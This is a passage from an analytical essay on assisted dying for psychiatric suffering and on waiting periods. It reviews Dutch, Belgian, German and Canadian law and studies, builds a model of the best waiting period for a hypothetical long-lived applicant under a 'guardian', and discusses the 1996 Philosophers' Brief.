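A future German parliament would be allowed to ask for stronger proof in some circumstances, so it could require more proof and a longer wait from a woman with 1,400 years ahead of her than from a man with six weeks to live. The court set no maximum wait. A year or two would probably be lawful, but 500 years would leave her with a right that exists only on paper, which the court rejected in 2020.

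The guardian could take the right away without any law, by preventing every suicide and stopping every helper. If it acted for the German state, the court's reasoning against section 217 would also apply to it, and it would have to leave her some real way to die. It probably could not refuse by arguing that nobody has to help, because the court based a doctor's right to refuse on freedom of conscience, which a state institution does not have. But the guardian could still satisfy the judgment by letting a willing person help her, if she could find one.

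## Psychiatric requests: can mental suffering be called incurable?

Under the German judgment, a mental disorder matters only if it is acute and influences a person's decision to die, and then it counts against them. In the Netherlands, a mental disorder can be the reason for an assisted death, and a request based only or mainly on one is called a psychiatric request. Curing cancer and old age would not necessarily cure despair, so these requests might outnumber all others in the guardian's world.

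### Chabot and the treatment his patient refused

The Dutch Supreme Court first accepted psychiatric suffering as a possible ground for assisted dying in 1994. The psychiatrist Boudewijn Chabot had helped a physically healthy woman of 50 to die. Both her sons were dead, and she had declined treatment for her grief. The court convicted Chabot because none of the colleagues he had consulted had examined her, but it did not punish him. According to *Organ Donation After Euthanasia in Patients Suffering From Psychiatric Disorders*, the court reasoned that unbearable and irreversible psychiatric suffering could justify a doctor's help, but it required a second, independent psychiatrist in future cases. The review committees still enforce this requirement.

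The court also held that suffering is normally not without prospect if the patient has freely turned down a realistic way to relieve it. The 2002 Act similarly requires doctor and patient to agree that no reasonable alternative exists. Under Dutch and Belgian guidelines, doctors should judge this from an "objective medical-psychiatric perspective" (Nicolini, Jardas and colleagues, 2023, *Irremediability in psychiatric euthanasia*).

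*Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering* (Van Veen, Widdershoven and colleagues, 2022) reports that 56% of the psychiatric patients whom Dutch doctors helped to die had refused some treatment. This doesn't prove that doctors ignore the rule that the patient must have no reasonable alternative. A patient who has tried ten treatments may have no reasonable alternative left when she declines the eleventh, though one who declines the first probably has several.

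Kim, De Vries and Peteet (2016) studied how doctors had decided such cases by reading the review committees' published reports on 66 psychiatric patients who died between 2011 and 2014. Forty-six were women, most had been ill for a long time, and more than half were lonely or socially isolated. In 16 cases, the doctors involved had disagreed, for instance about whether the patient could still recover. The reports were summaries written for the public, so we can't tell from them whether any particular patient was treatable. But if specialists who have met the same patient disagree in about a quarter of cases, the outcome may depend partly on which ones the patient sees.

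### The numbers, and the young

Psychiatric cases in the Netherlands rose from 41 in 2014 to 138 in 2023 and 219 in 2024, then fell to 174 in 2025. The RTE does not speculate about why they fell, and the drop could be chance. In 96 of the 174 cases, the doctor worked for Expertisecentrum Euthanasie, a national center for patients whose own doctors will not or cannot help them.

The dispute is fiercest over young adults. *Psychiatric Euthanasia in the Netherlands* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), a commentary by three psychiatrists who oppose the practice, reports that cases among people under 30 rose from 5 in 2020 to 30 in 2024. The psychiatrists think publicity has spread the idea of euthanasia among vulnerable young people and that a few willing doctors account for many of the deaths. In 2025, however, 17 different doctors handled the 19 cases among people aged 18 to 30. These figures are evidence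 against the claim about a few doctors, at least for that year, but they don't address the concern about publicity.

A majority in parliament supported a motion asking the government to consider adding a way to pause the practice to the law, in case something unforeseen happened. *Stand van zaken uitvoering moties en toezegging* (Hermans, 2026) records that the government concluded this was neither necessary nor desirable. Some institutions have become stricter on their own. Accare, a large provider of mental health care for children and adolescents, now has a guideline that is in principle against euthanasia for minors and young adults, because their brains and lives are still changing.

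*Requests for Medical Assistance in Dying by Young Dutch People* (Schweren, Rasing and colleagues, 2025) has the best data on young applicants. It covers the center's files on 353 people under 24 who made 397 applications, all on psychiatric grounds, between 2012 and mid-2021.

| Outcome | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant stopped the procedure | 188 | 47% |
| The center rejected the application | 178 | 45% |
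| The applicant died by suicide during the procedure | 17 | 4% |
| The applicant had an assisted death | 12 | 3% |

The remaining two applicants also died before the center reached a decision. More than half of those who stopped did so before completing the initial application. Some may have begun to feel better and others may have given up on the paperwork, but privacy rules kept the researchers from finding out.

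Half of the 12 who had an assisted death had started mental health treatment by the age of nine. The 12 typically had four diagnoses, most often including autism or depression, and had tried 11 or 12 different psychiatric drugs. All 12 had at some point received treatment against their will. Their procedures lasted about three and a half years on average, though one took little more than two months. Schweren and colleagues caution that the files don't show whether the care was good. A long list of treatments can include several that a hospital delivered badly or stopped too early.

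Preventing suicide is a weak reason to grant young people's requests, although particular applicants may have better ones. During the procedure, 17 applicants died by suicide, more than had an assisted death. Faster decisions and more approvals might have prevented some of these suicides, but to be sure of preventing all of them, the center would have had to grant every application, including those of more than 300 people who withdrew or were turned down. The study did not follow these people, so some may have died by suicide later, but it is very unlikely that most did.

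### Belgian patients who chose to go on living

*Euthanasia requests, procedures and outcomes for 100 Belgian patients* (Thienpont, Verhofstadt and colleagues, 2015) gives some idea of what happens when doctors say yes more often. It reviews the files of 100 adults who asked for euthanasia because of psychiatric suffering and attended an outpatient practice in the Dutch-speaking region between October 2007 and December 2011. Their average age was 47, 77 were women, and 90 had more than one disorder. Depression and personality disorders were the most common.

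Doctors accepted 48 of the requests, and 35 of these patients died by euthanasia. Eight others postponed or cancelled it because having the option gave them enough peace of mind to go on living. By the end of 2012, six of the 100 had died by suicide, two had died in other ways, and 57 were still alive.

Both sides can cite the eight patients. Supporters can say that taking a request seriously sometimes keeps a person alive. One of the German complainants had made a similar point about his own illness. Opponents can say that doctors had just judged these patients' suffering unbearable and untreatable, yet the patients found it bearable once they had permission to end it. If that can happen to eight of the 48, it might also have happened to some of the 35, given more time.

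The study doesn't firmly support either reading, because it had no comparison group and followed the latest patients for only about a year. The eight may also have been less ill than the others from the start. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that psychiatric suffering is a fixed quantity that a doctor can measure, because a change in what patients expected altered how much they could bear.

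### Predicting who will recover

To call a patient's suffering incurable, a doctor has to predict that it will not get better. Nicolini and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether doctors can predict this for treatment-resistant depression, which ethicists often treat as the clearest example of an incurable mental illness.

The term "treatment-resistant" has no settled meaning. One review counted 155 definitions in 150 studies. About half required that at least two treatments had failed, which can leave many others untried, and the definitions mostly concern drugs. A person can therefore be "resistant" without having had much psychotherapy or any of the more intensive treatments.

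They then looked at four studies that had followed such patients, in groups of 71 to 118, for about three years. The patients were severely depressed and, in the studies that reported how long they had been ill, the average was 16 to 22 years. Yet 60 to 69% improved substantially, most of them to the point of having few or no symptoms. Two of the studies found that people with more social support did better. This fits the loneliness that Kim and his colleagues found in the Dutch reports, and suggests that what looks like an incurable illness may be partly due to a life that doesn't suit the person.

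These studies are small, they all come from one research group, and two of them used the same patients. Many of the participants had just received specialist inpatient care that an ordinary patient might never get. The results also don't show that people who ask to die would do as well, because they often have a personality disorder or autism as well as depression. But the studies show that decades of illness do not prove that a person will stay ill.

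Finally, the review asked whether anyone can identify the patients who will not recover. The most realistic attempt followed 804 Dutch patients with depression, who received their usual treatment or none. A computer model correctly identified 47% of those who were still chronically depressed after two years. If one patient in five stays ill, picking a fifth of all patients at random would find only 20% of the lasting cases, so Nicolini and colleagues are too harsh when they describe the model's result as no better than chance. How good 47% is depends on how many people were wrongly predicted to stay ill. The model still missed more than half of the lasting cases, nobody had tested it on a second group of patients, and two years is a short follow-up for a decision about the rest of someone's life.

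A rough calculation shows why moderate accuracy isn't enough. Suppose 100 depressed patients ask to die, and 60 of them would recover if they lived. An assessor judges both groups with 80% accuracy, which is probably generous. She would call 32 of the 40 lasting cases incurable, along with 12 of the 60 patients who would recover. So 12 of the 44 people she approves, more than one in four, would have recovered.

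Dutch and Belgian experts have tried to reduce such mistakes by agreeing on minimum conditions for calling psychiatric suffering irremediable. *Irremediable Psychiatric Suffering in The Context of Medical Assistance in Dying* describes these conditions as "necessary, but not sufficient" and says that researchers still need to test their predictive value. It also points out that continuing a treatment that isn't expected to work can harm the patient. Agreement among experts could stop a patient's chances from depending on which doctor she sees, but decisions could still be wrong if the experts shared a mistake.

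### "Terminal" anorexia

In 2022 the American physician Jennifer Gaudiani and two co-authors proposed that some people with anorexia nervosa should count as terminally ill. The label would apply to patients aged 30 or over who had persisted with good specialist care, had capacity, and understood that they would die if they stopped treatment. Gaudiani partly wanted them to get the kind of palliative care that cancer patients receive. But the label also has legal consequences, since Oregon and the states that copied its law allow assisted suicide only for the terminally ill.

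Other specialists objected that nobody can identify a terminal stage of anorexia. A cancer usually continues to grow when treatment stops working, whereas a person with anorexia may improve after many years, and food can often reverse the physical damage. On this view, the patient is dying because she has stopped treatment, like the diabetic in the dispute over Oregon's law. A doctor who calls the illness terminal can also give a patient who already doubts she can recover another reason to stop trying.

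A review of cases, *Assisted death in eating disorders*, supports the objectors. It found that doctors described the patient's condition as irremediable, incurable or untreatable in 95% of cases, and in 58% they claimed a high degree of medical certainty. Their reasons included the stage of the illness, its duration and its resistance to treatment. The review found little evidence that these features predict the outcome in eating disorders, and some evidence directly against this. It also cites research in which doctors' forecasts were often wrong and tended to be too pessimistic.

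The defense of Gaudiani's proposal that I find most persuasive does not depend on prediction.

A woman with anorexia who has spent twenty years in and out of hospital may have a small chance of recovery and still reasonably decide that another attempt at treatment isn't worth it, as some cancer patients do. But her decision is harder to judge than theirs, because starvation itself affects mood and thinking, and the fear of gaining weight, which is part of the illness, can make a patient refuse the food that would treat it. She may explain her decision lucidly even though the disorder is influencing it.

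The retired Dutch psychiatrist Menno Oosterhoff has gone further and described some of his patients as "mentally terminal". According to Psychiatric Times, the concept has no basis in psychiatric science. The term may accurately describe how some people feel, but the studies of depression and eating disorders don't support predicting with certainty that they won't recover.

### Canada's postponements

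Canada has spent more than five years deciding whether to allow psychiatric requests. In 2021, Parliament opened MAID to people who were not dying, except those whose only condition was a mental illness. This exclusion was due to expire in March 2023, but Parliament extended it twice, most recently until March 2027. CityNews' *Justice minister says he will review MAID committee testimony before making decision* (2026) explains that, in the meantime, a person with both a psychiatric and a physical condition can ask for an assessment.

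A special committee of MPs and senators reported in 2024 that the country wasn't ready. A new version of the committee held hearings in the spring of 2026 and reached much the same conclusion in June, finding that neither the evidence nor the health system could yet support a safe and fair expansion.

Senators Moodie, Wallin and Wells rejected the committee's report. In their *Dissenting Report* (2026), they wrote that more than two-thirds of the 44 witnesses had already publicly opposed the expansion. The committee had not called the Canadian Psychiatric Association, and it heard few patients who wanted access. The senators also complained that witnesses had offered opinions and anecdotes instead of peer-reviewed research. They asked the government to refer the question to the Supreme Court of Canada. The committee's co-chair, Marcus Powlowski, had dismissed earlier complaints of bias, saying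 that the witnesses came from a list that all members had suggested.

An unbalanced list of witnesses is a good reason to distrust a committee, but the committee may still be right. Peer-reviewed research exists on whether doctors can identify incurable cases, and the review by Nicolini and colleagues supports the majority's view. A court could rule on whether the exclusion is discriminatory, but that would not help doctors predict recovery.

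On 7 October 2026, Justice Minister Sean Fraser announced that the government would make the exclusion indefinite. He cited the lack of agreement about when a mental illness is irremediable and the shortage of mental health care in some communities (Van Dyk, 2026, *Liberals to exclude people who solely suffer from mental illness from MAID*). The government put the exclusion into Bill C-41 three weeks later.

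Lisa Marr, a retired paramedic in Nova Scotia, called the decision "a stab in the back". She told CityNews, in *‘A stab in the back’* (2026), that she had been mentally ill for more than fifty years, since the age of five. She had seen over 20 psychiatrists and gone to a psychologist every week for ten years. The psychiatrist Mona Gupta said in the same article that Canadians had chosen to pretend people like Marr do not exist.

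### Certainty and equal treatment

Marr's complaint is partly about equality. If she had a painful nerve disease, she could qualify for MAID even after refusing every drug she found unacceptable, but because her suffering comes from a mental illness, she cannot qualify however many treatments have failed. Tim Holland, a doctor who has provided MAID since it became legal, argues that words such as "incurable" and "irreversible" are hard to apply in all areas of medicine, not just psychiatry. Doctors sometimes disagree about when a cancer has become incurable, and he thinks they can make the same judgment about mental illness, though it is harder.

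Sanjeev Sockalingam, chief medical officer of the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health in Toronto, thinks the difference is large enough to justify the exclusion for now. Diagnoses change, and patients whom doctors considered treatment-resistant sometimes recover. He wants agreed criteria for irremediability, a well-funded mental health system, and a reliable way to tell a request for MAID from suicidal intent.

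The last of these may be the hardest to provide. Some patients say they can tell a lasting wish to die from a suicidal crisis. In interviews that Schweren and colleagues cite, people with a lasting wish to die described it as stable and carefully considered, whereas their suicidal crises felt like being trapped and losing control. But all 12 of the young Dutch people who had an assisted death had a history of suicidality, so doctors often meet both in the same person. A wish that persists between crises is some evidence that the crises aren't causing it, but weaker evidence that depression isn't, because depression can also persist between crises.

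If doctors must be confident that a patient will never recover, hardly any psychiatric request can succeed today, and some requests from people with chronic pain should probably fail too. If the patient may decide which chances are worth taking, a doctor only has to tell her how uncertain the prognosis is. Nicolini and colleagues acknowledge that better data cannot settle which standard to adopt. Canadian law combines the two, requiring that the illness be incurable but letting the patient decide which relief is acceptable. This makes uncertainty alone a weaker reason for the law to treat mental illness differently.

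A defender of the exclusion can still point out that a doctor can reverse a wrongful refusal but not a wrongful death. This is a strong argument for caution with a 22-year-old. It is weaker for Marr, because she cannot get back the years she spends waiting either, and the people who ask her to wait have no particular treatment in mind.

### What the guardian could predict

The guardian would remove most of this dispute by curing people. It would also give everyone good care, so Fraser's worry about communities without mental health services would no longer apply. People whose illness came from loneliness might need company more than medicine. The guardian could help them find company, but could not force anyone to provide it.

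Suppose the guardian's forecasts are right 99% of the time. In the earlier group of 100 patients, 60 of whom would recover, it would wrongly call fewer than one incurable. Now suppose it can also cure 99% of all mental illness. Of 10,000 patients, only 100 would be incurable, and it would correctly identify 99 of them. But it would also call 99 of the 9,900 curable patients incurable, so half of the patients it called incurable could be cured. As cures become more common, incurable cases become rarer, and even a very accurate forecaster will often be wrong when it calls a patient incurable. The guardian should therefore try the treatment before relying on the forecast, which would catch nearly all its mistakes among patients willing to be treated.

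Long lives also make it harder to call an illness incurable. Schweren and colleagues mention that a young, physically healthy patient may live long enough for a new treatment to be discovered. Suppose the chance of finding a cure for her illness is 1% each year. The chance that one appears within 60 years is about 45%. Within 1,400 years, a cure is practically certain, so it would be false to say that she could never recover. Yet she would wait a century on average, and she might find every year of it unbearable. A guardian that refused all requests because a cure would eventually come could be cruel to her, even if it was right about the cure. If anyone in its world has a claim to an assisted death on medical grounds, she probably does.

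### Refusing a cure that removes the wish

The guardian could cure most psychiatric patients immediately, but some of them might refuse. Suppose the man of 40 who has wanted to die since he was 30 is severely depressed. The guardian offers him a painless treatment that would restore his sleep, energy and ability to enjoy things. He turns it down, even though it would probably end his wish to die.

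Under the rule from Chabot, his refusal of the cure would normally rule out assisted death, because he has a reasonable alternative. If the Canadian clause on acceptable treatment applied to mental illness, he could argue that his suffering was irremediable because he did not accept the cure. In Germany, someone would have to decide whether an acute disorder was influencing his decision, but not whether the disorder was curable.

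The man's refusal of treatment could be a symptom of his illness. *Notes on psychiatrist liability around the world regarding suicide* observes that it is difficult to establish whether a wish to die comes from an illness or from a rational choice, and the same is true of a wish to refuse treatment. Depressed people often believe that nothing will help them or that they don't deserve to feel better. If the man refuses because he is sure that the treatment will fail, the guardian can show him how it worked for thousands of people like him. If he understands those results but cannot believe that they apply to him, he fails an ordinary part of the test for capacity.

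He might instead say, as C did in the English case, that he knows he could get better and doesn't want to. If the guardian treated this answer as proof of illness, it would be arguing in a circle, saying that he wants to die because he is ill and that he must be ill because he won't stop wanting to die. No patient could disprove such a diagnosis. The guardian would need other evidence, such as whether he refuses only when his other symptoms are bad, whether he can weigh unrelated decisions, and whether he would have given the same answer before he became depressed. In anorexia, such evidence sometimes does show that the illness is causing the refusal.

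A healthy person can also have reasons to refuse a treatment that works. A woman who has lost both sons, like Chabot's patient, might decline therapy because she expects it to succeed and doesn't want to become someone who has got over their deaths. She may not realize that people who recover from grief usually go on loving the dead, and the guardian could tell her so. If she understands this and still refuses, many people without any disorder would recognize her reason, since few parents would take a drug to end their grief a week after their child's funeral.

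Whether her gratitude after treatment would help justify it depends on how the treatment works. If it restores her sleep and concentration and she then decides for herself that she wants to live, her gratitude is some evidence that the illness had been distorting her judgment. But the guardian might be able to make her want to live directly, without changing anything else in her life. She would be grateful for that too. Her gratitude wouldn't be evidence that the treatment was right, because the treatment would have produced the attitude from which she judged it. A drug that made a contented person want to die would also leave him approving of the result.

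The guardian could offer the depressed man a trial in which it lifts his depression for a year, without directly altering his wish to die, and then asks him again. The treatment would have served its purpose if he then wanted to live, and depression would be a much less likely explanation if he still wanted to die. A year is a small part of the life he may have left, so he would have little to lose by accepting. He might still refuse because he doesn't want a happier version of himself to make the decision. The guardian could then justify treating him against his will only if it had good evidence that he lacks capacity, not merely because the trial would be informative.

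The applicant isn't depressed, so a trial of this kind would change nothing. The guardian could offer only the treatment that acts directly on her wish to die. That treatment would count as a cure only if any lasting wish to die were classified as a mental disorder. Under that definition, nobody could be healthy and want to die, so her case would be decided before anyone had examined her. Without it, she has no illness for the treatment to relieve, so her refusal doesn't count against her under Chabot's rule.

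## Waiting periods: what happens to a wish to die when death is delayed

A delay might test the applicant's wish to die, though no treatment can. Most assisted-dying laws make at least some people wait between asking and dying, on the assumption that only a passing wish will fade in the meantime.

### How long people have to wait

| Law or bill | Minimum wait | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 15 days between the two spoken requests | Since 2020, no wait for a patient expected to die before it ends |
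| Canada, death not foreseeable | 90 days | Shorter if she is about to lose capacity |
| Austria | 12 weeks | Two weeks if she is in the last phase of a terminal illness |
| Dutch completed-life bill | Six months | None |

Canada sets no minimum waiting period for patients whose death is foreseeable, and the Dutch Act of 2002 sets none for anyone. Austria has allowed assisted suicide since 2022 for people with a terminal or a serious, lasting illness.

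The waits get longer, roughly, with the amount of life a person would lose by a mistaken decision to die. An Oregon patient has at most six months left, and the 15-day wait is just long enough to make her ask again on a different day. A Canadian whose death is not foreseeable may have decades left, and the 90-day wait also gives practitioners time to look for other ways to relieve her suffering. The Dutch bill is for people who may not be ill at all, and Podt's text requires six months between the first and third conversations with the counsellor.

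None of these periods seems to be based on a measurement of how long a wish to die lasts. The Council of State rejected the Dutch bill's original two-month period without proposing an alternative. Podt's reply, published by the Tweede Kamer, cites no study showing that six months is long enough.

### What the wait costs

A waiting period makes someone whose wish will not change live longer than she wants to. A dying patient may also die before it ends. Suppose half the patients who ask have less than 30 days to live, and their risk of dying is the same every day. About 29% would die during Oregon's 15-day wait. The same share of patients with a median of six months left would die during a 90-day wait, which helps explain why Canada doesn't impose one on the dying.

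Others lose capacity first, or die early to avoid losing it, as Audrey Parker did in Canada. Podt wrote to the Council that a minimum wait can feel too long to someone with a progressive disease such as dementia, and that people who find it too long may avoid the careful procedure altogether. She also pointed to the participants in the PERSPECTIEF study who had ended their lives between two interviews.

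Those participants weren't waiting for anyone's approval, so their deaths can't show that a waiting period drives people to suicide. The 17 young Dutch psychiatric applicants who killed themselves during the procedure are closer to what Podt had in mind, although they were in a long assessment rather than a fixed wait. Both groups show that a delay is not automatically safe, since a person told to wait six months may die before then.

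What happens during the wait probably matters as much as its length. Podt told the Council that old people often want to talk about their wish to die but can't do so with the people around them, and that being taken seriously can itself help. DutchNews' *D66 tightens checks in new version of ‘right to die’ legislation* (2023) quotes her on what their families say instead: "We'll cheer you up, mum." If some applicants lost their wish to die during the six months, the three conversations might be a bigger reason than the passage of time, so doubling the wait without adding any conversation might achieve very little.

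### People who were stopped

Opponents of a suicide barrier at the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco used to argue that people would only go somewhere else. In 1978 the researcher Richard Seiden tested this by tracing 515 people who had been restrained from ending their lives at the bridge between its opening in 1937 and the end of 1971. He compared them with 184 people a large hospital had treated after suicide attempts elsewhere.

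According to PsychiatryOnline, 94% of the 515 were still alive or had died of natural causes after an average of 26 years. That average is probably too high, because some of them had been stopped only seven years before Seiden published. Even so, very few of the people who were stopped later killed themselves.

The other 6%, about 31 people, died by suicide or in some other unnatural way. At today's American suicide rate, about two of 515 people would die by suicide in 26 years. Even if only half of the 31 deaths were suicides, that is roughly eight times the expected number. The crisis passed for most people, but the group's suicide risk remained much higher than the general population's.

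David Owens and colleagues found the same pattern in 2002, when they reviewed follow-up studies of people who had come to medical attention after harming themselves. Many harmed themselves again within a year. Even after many years, only a small minority had died by suicide, though the proportion was far higher than in the general population. Some of these patients had never intended to die, so the review is a less direct test than Seiden's.

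San Francisco has since tested the argument that people will go somewhere else on a larger scale, by finishing a continuous safety net along the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge averaged 2.48 suicides a month before the work began, 1.83 during installation and 0.67 afterwards, according to the Maryland Foundation for Psychiatry's *New Safety Nets Have Reduced Suicide Deaths At Golden Gate Bridge*. BMJ Group's *Findings highlight the importance of barriers to prevent suicides by jumping* reports the same 73% fall, which covers only the first 12 months. *Golden Gate Bridge deaths by suicide down 87%* (Rodríguez, 2026) reports four suicides in 2025, down from eight in 2024 and about 30 a year before the net. The bridge's general manager told The Spokesman-Review in early 2026 that the net was working as intended, though there had already been one death that year after seven months without any.

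These figures count deaths at one place, so they can't show what happened to the people who no longer died there. Suicides at Melbourne's West Gate Bridge stopped after it got a barrier, and *Structural intervention at one bridge* found no evidence of an increase at similar sites elsewhere in the state of Victoria.

*Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* compares only suicides by jumping, so some people deterred from the bridge may have killed themselves in other ways. But its results and Seiden's together make it hard to believe that most of them killed themselves elsewhere.

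### Waiting to buy a gun

A waiting period for handguns delays every buyer by a fixed number of days, whereas a barrier stops a person for an unknown time. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) studied these laws in the United States, where the wait is typically two to seven days. States introduced and dropped them in different years between 1970 and 2014. The study compared the change in gun deaths in each state that altered its law with the change in other states over the same period. With a waiting period, gun suicides were 7 to 11% lower, or 22 to 35 fewer a year in an average state.

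They then looked at 19 states that had to adopt a five-day wait between 1994 and 1998 because of a federal law. Gun suicides fell by 6%. Since these states had not chosen the wait, a local effort against suicide is less likely to explain the drop.

However, the finding disappears when the calculation allows each state to have its own long-term trend, and some versions suggest that a rise in suicides without guns offset part of the fall. Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, used a different method and estimated that waiting periods cut firearm suicides by only 2%, with a plausible range from a 9% fall to a 6% rise. They put the probability of any reduction at 71%. By contrast, Griffin Edwards and others concluded that delays could save hundreds of lives a year, according to UAB's *Study shows that gun purchase delays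 can reduce suicide rates*.

The largest estimate comes from Wisconsin, which repealed a 48-hour wait in June 2015. In *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, Powell (2026) calculates that handgun suicides over the next four years were about 30% higher than they would have been under the old law. The result is only just statistically significant by the usual standard. Wisconsin's rate was already rising before the repeal and was often higher than in any of the eight comparison states, so Powell had to estimate most of the effect indirectly. His results also attribute more than half of the effect to Indiana and Mississippi, which are not on his list of comparison states. This may be a labelling mistake, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

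A delay of a few days probably prevents some suicides, though nobody knows how many. The effect on the people it delays could be much larger than 2 or even 10%, because those figures also count people who already own a gun and don't have to wait. None of these researchers followed individual buyers to see who changed their minds.

### A crisis and an application

Someone in a suicidal crisis often acts quickly and tells nobody. One survivor described in PsychiatryOnline had taken a stranger's indifference as proof that no one cared, and he now calls his attempt impulsive. An applicant for assisted dying has to find a doctor, explain herself, sign forms and come back. A wish to die that lasts only an afternoon would usually pass before the first appointment, so the people who complete an application are mostly those whose wishes last longer. Seiden's 94% is therefore weak evidence of how many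 applicants would change their minds.

Their reasons differ too. An Oregon patient's cancer does not go away while she waits, and her reason for wanting to die may get stronger. The old people in the PERSPECTIEF study, whose wishes came and went with their circumstances, fall somewhere in between.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 99 of 100 people who want to die are in a crisis, that half of the remaining crises pass each week, and that the hundredth person has a settled wish. After 15 days, about 22 of the 99 would still want to die, so nearly everyone left would be in a passing crisis. After 90 days, the length of Canada's wait, practically only the settled person would remain. But if passing wishes had a half-life of six months instead of a week, about 71% of them would outlast the 90 days, so Canada's wait is far too short to filter out wishes that last many months.

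### Whether a longer life should mean a longer wait

It seems natural to make people wait in proportion to what they could lose. Oregon's 15-day waiting period is about 8% of the six months a patient may have left. The same share of the applicant's 1,400 years would be about 115 years.

A simple illustrative model, with invented numbers, suggests that this is far too long. Suppose that a share *p* of applicants have a wish that will pass, and that these wishes pass at a rate λ, so a fraction e^(−λt) of them remain after *t* years. The other applicants are settled, meaning they will never change their minds. Someone who dies when her wish would have passed loses *V* good years. Each year of waiting harms a settled applicant by *c*, also measured in good years. If *c* = 1, a year of unwanted life is as bad for her as losing a good year would be for somebody else.

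The average loss per applicant after a wait of *t* years is then

pVe^(−λt) + (1 − p)ct.

The first part is the cost of mistaken deaths, which falls as the wait gets longer. The second is the cost to settled people, which rises by the same amount every year. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as the first part falls faster than the second rises, that is, while λpVe^(−λt) is greater than (1 − p)c. The two are equal, and the total loss is smallest, at

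t* = (1/λ) ln(λpV / ((1 − p)c)).

Suppose nine in ten wishes would pass (*p* = 0.9), with a half-life of six months, and *c* = 1. The best wait is about 3.5 years if a mistaken death means losing 10 good years, and about 6.8 years if it means losing 1,000. The best wait nearly doubles when the loss is a hundred times as large.

Every six months of waiting halves the number of mistakes that remain, so another six months is enough to make up for a doubling of the stake. The wait therefore grows with the logarithm of the stake. Raising the stake from 10 years to 1,000 takes between six and seven doublings, which adds about 3.3 years to the wait.

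If 10,000 people applied to die and 9,000 of them would eventually change their minds, about 72 of the 9,000 would still want to die after a 3.5-year wait, and would die by mistake. After a 6.8-year wait, there would be fewer than one such death on average. If each mistaken death loses 10 years, the total loss with the shorter wait is about 720 years. If each loses 1,000 years, the total with the longer wait is about the same. The longer wait would keep the 1,000 people whose wish is settled alive against their will for another 3.3 years each.

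Someone who thinks a mistaken death is much worse than the lost years alone can multiply *V* by ten, but this adds only about 1.7 years to the wait. The half-life of passing wishes matters far more. If it were ten years, the best wait would be about 26 years for a stake of 10 and 93 years for a stake of 1,000.

For the applicant, with 1,400 years to lose and a half-life of six months, the best wait is about seven years. She has already wanted to die for ten. The wait in the model starts when the wish does, but legal waiting periods start at a request or a first assessment, partly because a doctor can't check how long a patient has wanted to die. The guardian presumably can, because it has been watching over her. If it accepts these numbers, it has no reason to make her wait longer.

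### Wishes that pass after decades

The model's weak point is its assumption that all passing wishes fade at the same rate. Some may take decades to fade. In the studies that Nicolini and colleagues reviewed, most of the depressed patients improved, even after many years of illness. Recovering from depression is probably related to losing a wish to die, though the two aren't the same.

Suppose 89 of every 100 applicants have a wish to die with a half-life of six months, one has a wish with a half-life of 30 years, and ten have a settled wish.

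| How passing wishes fade | Best wait if a mistake costs 10 years | Best wait if it costs 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| All with a half-life of six months | 3.5 years | 6.8 years |
| All with a half-life of ten years | 26 years | 93 years |
| Most with a half-life of six months, a few with 30 years | 3.5 years | 36 years |

When only 10 years of life are at stake, wishes that fade slowly barely affect the waiting period, because waiting for them to fade would make everyone with a settled wish to die wait decades so that a few people could live ten more years each. When 1,000 years are at stake, saving those few justifies the long wait. Once the wishes that fade quickly are gone, halving the number of temporary wishes that remain takes 30 years instead of six months. The waiting period therefore grows much faster with the number of years at stake than it did in the simple model.

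On these assumptions the applicant should wait about 51 years in total, or 41 more. But if three applicants in 1,000 had slow wishes instead of ten, and quick ones made up the difference, the best wait would drop to about eight years and she could die now. Nobody could tell these two populations apart with present data. No study has followed a wish to die for close to a century, and rejuvenated people might change their minds more slowly than we do, or more often.

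The guardian could find out by watching many people over a long time, but the first applicants would have to wait while it learned. It would also have a reason to extend the wait if someone changed her mind after 60 years, and again if someone else did after 90, so a person whose wish to die was settled could never be sure that she would be allowed to die.

Fixing the date at the start, and promising to keep to it unless the person withdrew, could make the wait easier to bear. The promise might comfort her as permission to die comforted the eight Belgian psychiatric patients who then went on living. That would lower *c*, the yearly burden of waiting, and in the model a lower *c* justifies a longer wait. The promise might also help some people to want to live, in which case the wait would do more than test whether their wish to die lasts.

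## Whether there is a right to die, and whether having it can harm

A waiting period can show that an applicant's wish to die is lasting, but not that she has a right to act on it. In December 1996, six American philosophers argued in a brief to the US Supreme Court that dying patients have such a right. Ronald Dworkin, Thomas Nagel, Robert Nozick, John Rawls, Thomas Scanlon and Judith Jarvis Thomson submitted the brief in *Vacco v. Quill* and a companion case from Washington state. They disagreed about much else; Rawls and Nozick, for example, had opposite views on whether the state may tax the rich to help the poor. In *Vacco*, the Court went on to uphold New York's ban on assisting suicide.

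### The Philosophers' Brief

*The Philosopher's Brief* (Dworkin, Nagel and colleagues, 1996) argues that a few decisions, such as those about religion, marriage, having children and death, shape the character of a whole life. People base these decisions on differing convictions about why life is valuable. Some patients fight death with every treatment available. Others do nothing to hasten it, even if they pray for it to come soon. Still others think a final month under sedation would disfigure the life they had made. The brief concludes that a government that forbids all help in dying imposes one of these attitudes on people who reasonably hold another.

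The philosophers also deny that killing is worse than letting die when the patient wants to die. A doctor who lets a patient bleed to death to get his organs wrongs him as much as one who kills him for them, because both bring about his death against his will. If the patient wants to die, neither switching off his ventilator nor prescribing a lethal drug violates his right not to be killed. The philosophers accept one difference between the two acts. The patient can compel a doctor to remove the ventilator but not to prescribe the drug, so the right to assistance they defend is a liberty to accept a willing doctor's help and not a claim to any doctor's help.

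The right is also limited. The state may protect people from decisions to die that are irrational, ill-informed, pressured or unstable, and its checks may err on the side of caution. The US government argued that no checks could be good enough, so a state could ban assistance in dying. The philosophers replied that a ban guarantees far more mistakes of the opposite kind, by forcing thousands of competent people to go on living in a way they find degrading.

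The Court unanimously rejected the right. But The New York Review of Books, which had printed the brief, reported that five of the six justices who wrote opinions had not rejected such a right in principle. The philosophers had relied heavily on an abortion judgment, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Court overruled in 2022. Their legal argument is therefore weaker than it was in 1996, though the moral argument does not depend on *Casey*.

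### When the person is not dying

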